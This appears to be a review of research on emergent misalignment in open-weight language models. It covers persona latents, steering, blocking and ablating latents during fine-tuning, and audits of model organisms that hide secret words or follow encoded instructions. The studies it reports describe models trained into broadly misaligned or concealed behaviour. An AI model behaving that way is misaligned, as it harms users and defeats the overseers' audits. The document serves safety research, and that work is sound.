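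The highest rates are probably somewhat inflated, because the team picked the best of many latents and strengths on one small set of questions. They also chose candidates whose descriptions sounded sinister, so the successful ones naturally have sinister labels. As a control, the team steered with 50 random latents from the same lists in three of the models. The average best misalignment rate was 0.06 to 0.20%, compared with 2.22 to 4.63% for the chosen latents. The labels therefore help predict which latents cause misalignment, although four out of five chosen latents did not cause it.

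Steering could also reduce misalignment. Subtracting Gemma 2's world-domination latent from the misaligned versions brought their misalignment rates close to 1%. Adding back a latent whose activation had fallen worked about as well. Adding the latent for the assistant's description of its own role cut the medical Llama model's rate from 22.92% to 1.67%. This matches OpenAI's finding for the assistant latents in GPT-4o, except that neither method made the open models' answers more coherent. The latents that best caused misalignment were not always the best at removing it, and the strongest in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to realign the models across the three subjects.

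### Looking for the characters in web text

According to OpenAI, a model learns its bad characters from pre-training text. Vetter and colleagues could not search their four models' pre-training text because the developers have not released it. They instead used one million web documents from Dolma 3, the public training data for the Olmo models, and ranked the documents by how strongly they activated each of 23 latents that had caused misalignment.

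The top documents included stories and fan pages about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and reports by vigilantes who present violence as self-defence. Documents that activated the sarcasm latents covered many subjects and shared only a mocking tone. Such text is a plausible source of the latents, but a document can activate a latent without having helped create it.

The team then tested whether these documents could misalign a model. For three of the latents, they selected 1,000 top documents, wrote a user prompt to match each one, and cleaned up the formatting without changing the meaning. Fine-tuning on these human-written answers mostly made the models incoherent. The highest misalignment rate was 4.58%, in a Gemma 3 model that gave incoherent answers 32.08% of the time. Wang and colleagues had seen similar incoherence in GPT-4o after training on human-written data.

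The result changed when GPT-4o mini used each document only as inspiration for a new question and answer. After training on these pairs, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.42% of the time, with incoherence below 10%. Pairs inspired by random documents gave 3.96% with the same training settings. The subject matter therefore contributes, but something about the rewritten text is also necessary. It might be the direct question-and-answer format or the way language models write. Nobody has yet tried human-written answers in the same format, which would separate these two explanations.

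Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character the model has already learned to the role of assistant, rather than teach it a new one. A story about a villain does not attach the villain to that role, because the villain is not answering the user.

### Blocking the latents during training

If a few latents cause the misalignment, preventing training from strengthening them should prevent the misalignment too. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested this in *BLOCK-EM* (February 2026), mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a copy of the model on bad financial advice to misalign it, then listed the latents at layer 20 whose activations had risen or fallen most. They kept a latent only if steering with it could both misalign the original model and reduce the copy's misalignment. They then adjusted the steering strength for each latent and chose the best 20.

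They then fine-tuned the original model again with an added penalty. Let z be a latent's activation in the model during training and z₀ its activation in a frozen copy of the original on the same text. The penalty for a latent that rises with misalignment is

max(0, z − z₀)²

and for one that falls it is max(0, z₀ − z)². The training objective is the ordinary loss plus λ times the sum of these penalties, averaged over the tokens of the answers. Suppose a rising latent has z₀ = 2. If training pushes it to 5, the penalty is 9, but if it drops to 1, the penalty is 0. Training can thus change the latent freely in the safe direction.

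After ordinary fine-tuning on financial advice, 40% of answers to a separate set of test questions were misaligned. With λ = 1,000 the rate was 21%, and the answers were almost as coherent as before. With λ = 100,000 it fell to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. With all the layers after layer 20 frozen, the misalignment rate fell from 38% to 3% while incoherence stayed near its original level.

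Blocking the same 20 latents also reduced misalignment when the team trained on other subjects, such as health, law and car maintenance. At λ = 13,000, misalignment fell by 93% on average over six datasets, while incoherence rose by 2.72 percentage points. Success at the training task fell by only about 4%, and because that task was to give bad advice, the models remained harmful within the subject they were trained on. Blocking gave a better balance between safety and task performance than preventative steering and three other defences.

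Blocking random latents did not prevent misalignment, and blocking the latents that had changed most helped only partly, so the steering tests were essential for selecting which latents to block. Because these tests select latents for their effects rather than their meaning, the experiment provides good evidence that a few latents matter but little evidence about whether they represent characters.

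The protection also faded when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more passes through the data. Misalignment gradually returned even with a strong penalty. It also returned with the later layers frozen, so changes in those layers could not be the only cause. Replacing the activations at layer 20 with the original model's as each token was generated removed the misalignment, so the cause was already present at that layer, outside the 20 blocked latents. A new search there found other latents that could steer the model towards misalignment, and blocking both sets kept the rate of misalignment lower. A developer who relied on a fixed list of blocked latents would need to keep testing the model's behaviour as training continued.

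### A model told to be evil behaves differently

Li and colleagues object to the persona explanation itself. They had found that a fine-tuned model misbehaves less on prompts that lie further from its training data. If fine-tuning had simply given the model an evil character, they argue, a model instructed to be evil should show the same pattern. They compared three versions of each of four models on 2,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena: one fine-tuned on insecure code, one with a system prompt telling it to be evil, and one shown eight examples of evil answers before each prompt. The table gives the correlation between a prompt's distance from the insecure code data and how evil the answers were.

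| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Told to be evil | Shown evil answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.856 | −0.079 | +0.228 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.644 | −0.280 | −0.005 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.645 | −0.663 | +0.773 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.836 | +0.693 | +0.720 |
| Average | −0.745 | −0.082 | +0.429 |

The fine-tuned models show a consistent pattern that the prompted ones lack. This rules out the simplest persona account, in which fine-tuning has the same effect as an instruction to be evil and makes the model equally evil everywhere.

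The average of −0.082 makes the contrast look cleaner than it is, because it comes mostly from a strong negative correlation in Olmo and a strong positive one in Gemma that nearly cancel. Olmo shows almost the same correlation when told to be evil as after fine-tuning, but the opposite pattern when shown evil examples instead. Prompting a model to be evil therefore produces more than one kind of behaviour, which makes it a poor standard for how a model with an evil persona should act.

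The persona explanation could also hold if the character appears more often in some conversations than in others. Fine-tuning might strengthen a malicious character most on prompts that resemble the training data. A prompt's distance from that data would then help determine when the character appears, and the character would determine what the answer is like. The GPT-4o model that Dubiński and colleagues trained mostly on insecure code fits this explanation, since its misalignment became common only when a prompt asked for a coding format.

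This reply could make the persona account compatible with any result. A direct test would measure a persona latent on prompts near to and far from the training data, and check whether it predicts bad answers better than distance does. Li and colleagues compared only distances and answer scores. They also used only insecure code in this comparison, whereas most of the open-weight evidence for persona latents comes from models trained on harmful advice.

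*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes revising the persona account. It argues that fine-tuning on harmful data both moves the assistant towards a darker character and damages the model's ability to keep different characters distinct. The evidence comes mainly from questionnaires that models answered while playing various roles. If the argument is right, a misaligned model might not consistently behave like any one villain, and comparing it with a model playing a villain would miss part of what has changed.

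### How the open and closed studies compare

Researchers outside OpenAI have reproduced most of the pattern that OpenAI reported. In open models too, harmful fine-tuning strengthens latents for jailbreaks and sarcasm and weakens latents for the assistant, and steering with single latents can cause or remove misalignment. They have not reproduced the finding that one latent separates misaligned models from aligned ones. Differences between the studies also limit the comparison.

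| | OpenAI's work on GPT-4o | Sparse autoencoder studies of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Undisclosed | 1 to 27 billion parameters |
| Fine-tuning | All weights | Mainly LoRA adapters |
| Size of the dictionary | 2.1 million latents | About 60,000 to 262,000 latents |
| Pre-training data | Available to OpenAI | Undisclosed for Llama, Qwen and Gemma |
| Reinforcement learning | Misaligned o3-mini by rewarding bad answers | Not tested |
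| Who can check the latents | OpenAI | Anyone with the hardware |

Gemma 3 27B, the largest of the four models that Vetter and colleagues studied, has the latent most like OpenAI's and the strongest steering effect. Its size may be the reason, but its autoencoder also has twice as many latents as the others, and four models are too few to separate the two explanations.

Some open models allow a closer look at pre-training than Vetter and colleagues had. OLMo-3's developers released its training data and copies of the model saved during pre-training, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from those copies. An outsider could in principle trace a latent in such a model to text the model actually learned from. Reinforcement learning remains a larger gap in the research. Vetter and colleagues cite several studies in which it caused emergent misalignment, including in models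 not made by OpenAI, but their own experiments and those on BLOCK-EM used only supervised fine-tuning.

The work on open-weight models relied on autoencoders that other groups had trained and released. Arditi and Chen supplied them for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope project supplied them for the Gemma models. Ustaomeroglu and Qu used a Goodfire autoencoder for their main experiments, then used autoencoders from EleutherAI and Arditi to repeat the experiments on a smaller Llama model and on Qwen. They also released their lists of latents, so others can block the same latents without repeating the search.

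In 2025, Arditi and Chen reported persona latents in Llama and Qwen. Their list included three of the four Llama latents that later caused misalignment in Vetter and colleagues' experiments, and one of the five Qwen latents, although the two groups selected latents differently. Both groups used the same autoencoders, so the overlap does not show that training a new one would produce the same latents. Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts Arditi's Qwen autoencoder, which has 131,072 latents, and readers who doubt a label can look up the latent by its number.

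## July 2026, testing whether the structure exists before fine-tuning

Soligo and colleagues extracted their shared direction from models that were already misaligned. Such a direction may cause the misbehaviour, or it may be a by-product that appears in the activations whenever a model writes harmful answers. Ablating it can show that the misaligned model relies on it, but not that it existed before fine-tuning, since training might have created it. To show that it existed earlier, a researcher has to find the structure in the model before fine-tuning and then interfere with it during the harmful training, which takes access to activations, weights and gradients.

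Two July 2026 studies of Qwen2.5 tested whether the structure exists before fine-tuning. Nadaf worked on the 14B-Instruct model, and Drake and Eberstadt worked mostly on the 32B models. Both studies concluded that something like a misaligned character exists before the harmful training begins. They seem to disagree about what happens when a developer tries to counteract it during training.

Nadaf contrasts two explanations of emergent misalignment. In the first, the model treats harmful answers as evidence about who wrote them. It already represents different kinds of author, and training shifts that representation towards a reckless one, which affects its answers on every topic. In the second, training changes whatever weights reduce the loss, and some of those weights also affect unrelated behaviour. Only the first explanation requires a structure that exists before fine-tuning.

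### A subspace from two descriptions of the speaker

In Nadaf's method, the untouched model first answers a question under a neutral system prompt. It then reads that answer twice, once after a description of a writer who gives dangerously reckless guidance and once after a description of a careful and helpful one. Because the answer is identical both times, any difference in the activations over its words must come from the description. Persona vectors are instead computed from answers that the model wrote under opposing instructions, so they also pick up differences in wording.

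For each of the four subjects (medicine, finance, sports and code), twelve questions and 24 layers give 288 difference vectors. Nadaf keeps the four directions that best capture these vectors, which span a four-dimensional subspace of the residual stream.

To compare two such subspaces, Nadaf uses their four *principal angles*. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest that remains among directions at right angles to those already used. The overlap is

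overlap = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + cos²θ₃ + cos²θ₄) / 4

The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. It would be 0.5 if all four angles were 45 degrees. Two random four-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space have an average overlap of 4/5,120, or 0.00078. The overlap for the six pairs of subjects averaged 0.513, 657 times the random average, and ranged from 0.479 to 0.545.

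The factor of 657 is less impressive than it sounds, because almost any consistent instruction would apparently beat the random baseline. Nadaf built comparison subspaces the same way from descriptions of writing style, such as formal versus casual, and of topic. The style subspaces overlapped across subjects by 0.801, about 1,025 times chance, and the topic subspaces by 0.455, about 582 times chance.

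A more informative test checks whether the persona subspace only captures style. Nadaf merged the four subjects into one eight-dimensional core for each type of description. The persona core overlapped the style core by 0.182 and the topic core by 0.097, so about 82% of the persona core lies outside the style core. The model therefore represents a reckless speaker separately from these particular styles, although a reckless speaker also writes somewhat differently.

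### What the first training step does

If the structure is already there, harmful data might start to pull on it immediately. To measure this, Nadaf chose a fixed misaligned answer and a fixed aligned answer of similar length for each test question, and defined a margin:

M = log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer)

A rise in M means that the model has come to favour the misaligned answer more. The first step of Adam, the optimiser, divides each weight's gradient g by its own size, so every weight moves by the same amount and only the sign matters:

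u = −g/|g| = −sign(g)

This step changes the margin by approximately the dot product of u and the margin's gradient. Suppose a model has two weights, the training gradient is (0.3, −0.02) and the margin's gradient is (−2, 0.5). Then u = (−1, 1) and the dot product is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, so the step shifts the model towards the misaligned answer.

Nadaf compared insecure code with the teaching version of the same code. The insecure version raised the margin more in 69% of 75 groups of test questions. The difference was only about 7% as large as the effect the two datasets shared, but it was statistically significant. The reason for writing insecure code therefore affected the first update.

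The table gives the cosine between each first fine-tuning step and the margin's gradient. The absolute sizes of these cosines are harder to reconcile with the idea that bad data activates a bad character already in the model.

| Data behind the first step | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Insecure code with answers shuffled between requests | 0.0317 |
| Harmless chat | 0.0235 |
| Insecure code | 0.0194 |
| Secure code | 0.0184 |
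| Insecure code requested for teaching | 0.0179 |
| Random direction | 0.000003 |

The first training step on harmless chat pushed the model towards misaligned answers more than the first step on insecure code did, so an auditor could not use this measurement to tell a dangerous dataset from a safe one. The first step is also a poor guide to the final result of training, since the complete weight changes of three models misaligned by bad advice scored only 0.0028 to 0.0037.

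The first-step measurement predicted which questions' margins would move most over 375 steps, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. But the measurement from one dataset predicted the other dataset's effects nearly as well, so it mainly identifies questions on which the model is easy to move. The judged answers did not show the effect of intent either, since models trained on the teaching data gave, if anything, more misaligned answers than those trained on insecure code.

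Another test of the two explanations varied the number of subjects while keeping the amount of bad data fixed. If the model infers an author, four kinds of bad advice should be stronger evidence about that author than one. Training on four subjects together raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 12.6 nats more than adding up four separately trained adapters did. On the full margin, which also counts the aligned answers, the difference was −9.2 nats. The judge classified 26.9% of answers as misaligned for the mixture and 15.4% on average for single subjects, a difference that chance could explain. The test does not clearly favour either explanation.

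### Removing the subspace and adding it

The intervention experiments are the strongest part of Nadaf's study. They use a version of the persona subspace with up to four dimensions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30, which Nadaf saved before training any misaligned model. If the columns of Q are its directions, the removal is

h → h − QQᵀh

This is ablation applied to several directions at once. Nadaf trained a LoRA adapter on risky financial advice with this operation running on every pass. The operation also blocks training gradients along those directions. Nadaf switched it off before testing the model, so the results reflect what the weights had learned.

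| Intervention | Misaligned answers without it | Misaligned answers with it | With a random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the subspace throughout training | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Removing it only while a finished model answers | 27.9% | 17.7% | 28.2% |
| Adding its leading direction to the untouched model | 0.0% | Up to 45.4% | 0.0% |

The first result held up under several changes. It was the same for advice on extreme sports, where ordinary training gave a misalignment rate of 25.9%. After a second pass through the financial data, the rate was 0.024%, whereas in the BLOCK-EM experiments misalignment returned with longer training. The subspace also overlaps a direction for the model's usual assistant character, with an average cosine of 0.565, so removing the subspace might have worked by disturbing that character. But the rate was still 0.0% when the overlap was taken out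 first.

However, the model also stopped giving bad financial advice, which fell from about 90% of financial test questions before the intervention to none afterwards. The model may simply never have learned the harmful task, leaving nothing to spread to other subjects. A model fine-tuned on harmless data kept all its measured skill under the same removal, but skill was scored on the same alignment scale, which a well-behaved model passes automatically. Nadaf acknowledges that the experiment cannot distinguish removing misalignment from removing the ability to represent a character at all.

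The random control is also limited, because a random subspace with the same number of dimensions carries far less of the model's activity than the persona subspace does. Removing a high-activity subspace unrelated to personas would have been a harder test, but Nadaf did not run it.

Removing the subspace from a model that has already learned to misbehave avoids the problem of whether training succeeded. In this test, the subspace accounted for about a third of the misalignment. The rest may come from outside the subspace, or the removal method may be too weak to eliminate it.

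In the addition experiment, Nadaf measured the strength of the added vector as a fraction of the typical length of an activation vector. Misalignment rose from 0.3% at a strength of 0.15 to 5.6% at 0.20, 19.8% at 0.25 and 45.4% at 0.30, where 98% of answers were still coherent. At 0.50, only 4.7% were coherent. Ordinary Qwen therefore contains a direction that can make it broadly misaligned without fine-tuning, as work on persona vectors had also suggested. This does not show that harmful fine-tuning uses that direction.

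### Working on the weights or the data instead

Nadaf then tried to stop the weights from writing into the subspace by removing that component from each weight gradient. With this filter, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% for an unfiltered run. Keeping only that component reduced misalignment to 11.5% and roughly halved the learning of the narrow task.

As with the rank-one adapter, the weights can apparently write outside the subspace, and later layers can carry the result into it. But the comparison with the activation experiment is loose, because that experiment trained adapters on seven types of weight matrix and this one trained them on only two.

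Editing the weights after training, or before any harmful training, did not work either. Nadaf tried three edits:

- The first tried to isolate a general tendency to misbehave from the ability to depict a bad author, then remove only the tendency. The ability fell more than the tendency did.
- The second subtracted the persona component from the weight changes of three misaligned models. That component made up only 0.3% of the change, and subtracting it did not selectively reduce misalignment.
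- The third removed the subspace from what certain layers of the untouched model could write. Steering still brought out misalignment at the same strength as before. When Nadaf extracted the persona subspace again, about 97% of it lay within the space that the edit was supposed to have cleared.

These failures are limited evidence against weight editing in general. All three edits relied on the assumption that a direction useful for reading the activations is also the right one to remove from the weights. Nadaf judged the edits by the probabilities of fixed answers and did not have the model generate new ones.

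A different constraint kept training from altering the weight directions that had changed in three misaligned models. It lowered the margin for misaligned answers by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for a random constraint. It also cut the model's measured ability to portray a bad character on request from 9.31 to 3.50, while the random constraint left that ability intact. A developer might want to keep that ability, since writing fiction and recognising manipulation may both depend on it.

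Changing the training data can reduce misalignment with less damage. Drake and Eberstadt tested *inoculation*, an existing method that adds an instruction to the training prompts. They used the instruction to describe the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise. Misalignment in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct fell from 4.75% to 0.0%, and the share of coherent code rose from 65% to 87%. Nadaf found that a similar instruction also weakened the first training step's push towards misaligned answers, but did not complete a training run with it.

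Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, compared deleting bad training examples with correcting them. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, trained with a rank-one adapter on an equal mixture of bad medical advice and harmless chat, had a misalignment rate of 28.5%. Deleting a quarter of the bad examples lowered the rate only to 26.8%, while replacing the same examples with correct answers lowered it to 19.5% and improved the model's medical advice. Both methods require knowing which examples are bad, but not where the misaligned character is located in the model.

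### Transplanting a direction between models

Drake and Eberstadt tested cause differently, by checking whether a direction taken from one model would misalign another that had never seen the harmful data. The source was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct after LoRA training on insecure code, and the recipient was the base model, which shares only its pre-training with the source. They added the source's difference-of-means direction to the recipient's activations at one late layer.

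Over three training seeds, 2.83% of the recipient's answers were misaligned with the transplanted direction (roughly 23 in 800), against about 1.1% with random directions (roughly 9 in 800). A larger run with 2,000 answers gave 3.55% with the transplanted direction and 0.90% with a random one, and a smaller test with a sentiment direction gave 0.38%. The misaligned answers covered all eight standard questions. Drake and Eberstadt left out a fourth seed because its source model had produced only one misaligned answer among 251 coherent prose answers, too few to extract a direction.

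The effect is small but appears specific to the misalignment direction. It shows the base model can respond to a direction that harmful training brought out in a related model. Because the direction comes from a misaligned model, the effect is weaker evidence than Nadaf's that the base model already had the structure in that form.

Drake and Eberstadt added the direction to instruction-tuned models in a related test, but misalignment did not appear, even after they adjusted the strength. Nadaf's untouched model was also instruction-tuned, yet it reached 45.4%. Nadaf used a smaller model, steered it at three middle layers instead of one late layer, and took the direction from descriptions of a speaker instead of from answers. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and neither study varied them one at a time.

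Drake and Eberstadt also ran an ablation on a 32B model they had misaligned by training all its weights on bad medical advice. Ablating the model's own direction in the most effective group of layers cut misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%, while a random ablation left it near 22%. Ablating in every layer reduced it to 3.1% but damaged coherence. Removing the direction from the insecure-code model did not help.

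### Why pushing away from the direction backfired

Drake and Eberstadt found that subtracting the direction during training roughly doubled the misalignment rate, which looks like the opposite of Nadaf's finding. Both studies worked against a misaligned character during training, but the steered model was Qwen2.5-7B, which is much smaller than the one in the ablation experiment.

| Study | Operation | When | Model and training | Misalignment rate | Random control |
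|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadaf | Remove a subspace | During training | 14B, LoRA, financial advice | 27.7% to 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Remove one direction | During training | 32B, LoRA, insecure code | 4.75% to 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Remove one direction | After training | 32B, all weights, medical advice | 21.4% to 9.8% | About 22% |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Subtract a fixed amount of one direction | During training | 7B, all weights, medical advice | 24.2% to 49.7% | 15.5 to 19.4% |

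The increase is unlikely to be due to chance in one run. It appeared with all three training seeds, and a weaker subtraction with the first seed gave an intermediate rate of 37.8%. Drake and Eberstadt report all three seeds, although Nadaf describes the result as coming from a single seed.

Nadaf's explanation is that removing a direction differs from steering away from it. Suppose that giving bad advice requires an activation to extend 2 units along the direction. If steering subtracts 4 units during training, the weights can learn to produce 6, which leaves the required 2. When the steering stops, all 6 units remain. Removal sets the extent to 0 whatever the weights produce, so training can't restore the 2 units by making the weights produce more.

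Drake and Eberstadt also attribute the increase to compensation, but they infer this from the model's answers and do not report how far the activations moved along the direction after training.

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) provides some related evidence from five models with steering built permanently into the weights. Later fine-tuning sometimes restored the original behaviour while leaving the steering edit in place. Training can therefore work around steering without undoing it. The study did not test whether the restored behaviour still depended on the steered direction, so it does not confirm the specific kind of compensation proposed here.

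Nadaf goes further and argues that the operation must be what matters, because Drake and Eberstadt's ablation lowered misalignment with the same data and training method. But as the table shows, they did that ablation after training and on a model more than four times as large. When they removed the direction during training, they used insecure code and LoRA. Neither paper compares removal with steering during training while keeping the model, data and method the same.

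The number of directions removed may also matter. Nadaf removed up to four at each of three layers and eliminated misalignment, while Drake and Eberstadt removed one at each of several late layers and left about a third of it. When only one direction is removed, training can produce misalignment through others, much as it did through new latents in the BLOCK-EM experiments. Removing more directions may also do more damage. Nadaf's model lost its trained behaviour entirely, whereas Drake and Eberstadt's still wrote insecure code in 8.0% of its coherent code answers, compared with 10.4% under random removal. This comparison is confounded too, because Nadaf trained on bad financial advice, which resembles broad misalignment more closely than insecure code does.

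The two studies also differ on how much structure the datasets share. Nadaf's three advice models shifted their activations in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90. Drake and Eberstadt compared directions after *whitening*, which rescales the activations so that directions in which all text varies strongly no longer dominate. Whitening reduced the cosine between their financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. Insecure code and medical advice had the highest cosine of any two datasets, at 0.27. Estimates from separate insecure-code runs had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84, so noise alone cannot explain the low figures.

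If each dataset has a largely separate direction, training could still use the others after one is removed, and removing Nadaf's broader subspace might work because it covers several. Nadaf never tested the removal on insecure code, the dataset for which other studies find the least agreement.

Full fine-tuning could make the problem worse. Misalignment in the fully fine-tuned medical model was spread over many directions, so training has more ways to compensate there than with a small adapter. Developers intervening on activations currently have better evidence for removing a direction than for subtracting a fixed amount of it, but the safer choice could depend on the training method.

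### How early the structure appears

Nadaf found the subspace in a model that had already gone through instruction tuning and safety training, so either stage could have created it. Drake and Eberstadt tested the base model, where their direction separated misaligned from aligned answers with an AUROC of about 0.89 (0.84 to 0.93 across four seeds). Some of the relevant information is therefore present before instruction tuning, although any model that can recognise harmful text might give a similar result.

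The predictions Zhang and colleagues made from activations before fine-tuning also worked with the base model, which also suggests that the structure originates early. Nadaf also cites Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who extracted persona vectors from copies of a model saved early in pre-training. Those vectors still steered the finished model, but their cosine similarity to the finished model's own vectors was only about 0.3, so the representation evidently kept changing.

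Changing the pre-training text has not yet prevented emergent misalignment. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice et al., 2026) describes four models whose pre-training text about AI differed, including one given extra text about aligned AI. That model behaved better before fine-tuning, but all four became misaligned after training on medical, financial or sports advice. If pre-training does supply the bad character, text about AI is probably not its only source. Stories about human villains may be another, since Vetter and colleagues found that they strongly activate the latents that cause misalignment. Pre-training a model without such stories would test this.

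## 2025 to 2026, how the training recipe changes what interpretability finds

Researchers made most of the open models described so far by fine-tuning finished chatbots on a few thousand examples of one kind. A model that became misaligned by accident would have had longer and more varied training. MacDiarmid and colleagues warned in 2024 that backdoor training might itself create the signal their probe detected. Since late 2025, several groups have tested how much the way a model organism is trained affects what interpretability tools find in it.

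### Reading the training subject off unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared fine-tuned models with their originals on text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. They ran both models on 10,000 samples of web text and looked only at the first five tokens of each. At the middle layer, they subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's, then averaged over the samples at each position j:

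d(j) = average of (h_after − h_before) at token j

This average usually indicated the subject of the training data, which would be unexpected if fine-tuning affected the model only on relevant text.

The researchers interpreted the difference vector d in several ways. They steered the fine-tuned model along d while it answered 20 everyday requests. When asked for a clean joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a steered version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on risky financial advice wrote about tripling the risk and high-growth stocks. They also used Patchscope, which inserts the vector into a prompt made of repeated words ("man → man", "hello → hello"), so that the model tends to output words for whatever the vector represents. For the same model, the top words included "stocks", "options" and "investments".

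The 33 model organisms tested had 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had trained on the harmful-advice datasets, and six played a game in which they hinted at a secret word. The remaining model had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers. Its training data contained no text about cats, yet Patchscope returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

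Minder and colleagues measured how useful these readings are by giving them to an agent running on GPT-5 and asking it to work out the purpose of each model's training. A second model graded each answer from 1 to 5.

| What the agent had | Models with a grade of at least 2 | Models with a grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
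| Ordinary answers and 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 requires identifying only the general topic for the false-fact models, and either the topic or the fact that the advice was bad for the advice models. Learning that a model was trained on medical text gives an auditor a useful lead, but doesn't show that the model is misaligned. Using only the activation differences, the agent recognised misaligned data or odd behaviour in three of the six advice models.

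### Overfitting as the cause

Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. Every training example concerns the same subject, so the model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time, whatever the input. They tested this on three small models by resetting one component of the fine-tuned activation h to its value h₀ in the original model. With d scaled to length 1, the operation is

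h → h + ((h₀ − h)·d)d

On the fine-tuning data, this raised the loss in all three models, so the trace had been helping there. On unrelated web text, it lowered the loss in the Qwen and Llama models, as overfitting predicts. It raised the loss slightly in the Gemma model, but by about as much as comparison vectors did, so that case is unclear.

Full fine-tuning left a slightly stronger trace than low-rank adapters did, so the adapters aren't the cause. Ablating the difference vectors throughout training, much as Nadaf did with the persona subspace, weakened the trace only modestly.

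Ordinary chat training seems to leave no comparable trace. When the researchers compared three chatbots with their base models, they found no clear trace of the chat data, although they had to use a public chat dataset in place of the undisclosed originals. They then compared some models trained on false facts with base models from before chat training, so that the difference included both the chat training and the false-fact training. The agent could still identify what the false facts were about, so the final, narrow round of training had left a clearer trace than the chat training before it.

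Minder and colleagues doubt that narrowly trained model organisms are realistic test cases, because a tool may do well on them by detecting a trace that ordinary training would not leave.

### Activation oracles and two lenses

Later work used three further tools. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, explain how to build an *activation oracle*, the question-answering tool that AuditBench also tried. The oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, the researchers add the activation v they want to ask about, rescaled to the length of the activation h already there:

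h → h + |h| · v/|v|

Each oracle's training set had about a million examples. These were questions about the instructions a model had received, yes/no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the text that produced the activations. None of the examples used activations from a fine-tuned model.

The oracles nevertheless revealed some of what fine-tuning had put into a model. For 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B that each hide a secret word, an oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box tool. On Llama models that secretly follow an encoded instruction, the rates were 59% and 52%. These rates are modest, but an oracle needed only a single question, while the earlier tools needed a pipeline tuned to each task.

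The *logit lens* is simpler. A language model turns its last activation into word predictions by normalising it and multiplying by an output matrix W. The logit lens does this early, with an activation h from a middle layer:

word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(h))

Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The logit lens applies W directly to h, but earlier layers may represent the same content differently from the last layer, in which case W fits them poorly. The *Jacobian lens*, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), corrects for this by replacing h with J·h, where J is a matrix of derivatives that estimates how a change at the middle layer would alter the last one. At the last layer no correction is needed, so the two lenses agree.

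### Three harmless quirks and seven ways to plant them

In July 2026, Szablewski and colleagues used all three tools and steering to test how much the training method matters. *The Model Organism Lottery* covers 61 models based on OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, with three harmless quirks. One set has learned eight false facts about baking cakes, such as that the oven should be at 450°F. Another favours Italian food, and the third brings up submarines whenever a conversation turns to the military.

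The team planted each quirk in seven ways. Three of them fine-tune a finished chatbot: on example conversations, on synthetic documents, or on pairs of preferred and rejected answers (DPO). Each of these has a second version that mixes in an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh method, *integrated* training, is meant to be more realistic. OLMo's developers publish their training data, so the team could alter or add a small part of it, less than 2.5% of some 378,000 preference pairs, and rerun that whole stage of training. The quirk then arrives together with the rest of the model's manners. (Gemma's data isn't public, so its integrated versions went through an extra round of training on the altered OLMo data.)

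Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until the models trained to have the same quirk showed it about equally often, which AuditBench did not do. In the OLMo models, the rates were roughly 23 to 31% for the cake facts, 9 to 15% for Italian food and 75 to 81% for submarines. The models kept in the main results almost never showed the quirk on unrelated questions. Szablewski and colleagues also had a language model read answers to unrelated questions and guess what was odd. It seldom succeeded, and they excluded the submarine models trained on documents, for which it sometimes did.

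The readings varied widely even with the behaviour held steady. For each OLMo submarine model, the table gives the probability that the logit lens assigned to quirk-related words at the last layer when applied to the difference between that model and its original.

| Training method | Military questions answered with a mention of submarines | Probability on related words |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 75.2% | 68.7% |
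| Conversations, mixed | 76.6% | 16.2% |
| Preference pairs | 74.9% | 20.8% |
| Preference pairs, mixed | 77.5% | 9.5% |
| Integrated | 80.5% | 3.4% |

The integrated model mentions submarines most often but has by far the weakest trace. In the lens tests, the judge that decided which words were related knew the quirk, so the percentages measure how much evidence was visible, and an auditor who didn't know the quirk might have missed it. The tests with activation oracles and steering were stricter, because the model that had to name the quirk didn't know it in advance.

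No training method consistently produced the models that were easiest to interpret. The ranking varied by quirk and tool, and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma. The most consistent pattern was that integrated models had the lowest or second-lowest scores for oracles and steering in essentially every comparison, but the logit lens worked comparatively well on the integrated Italian-food model. Rebuilding the submarine models from wholly synthetic examples made them harder to interpret at the same strength of behaviour.

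Chance in training explains little of this, since the scores barely changed when the team retrained the OLMo cake models with the data in two other orders. That check would have been more convincing with another quirk, because the tools already did poorly on the cake models, which left less room for the scores to vary.

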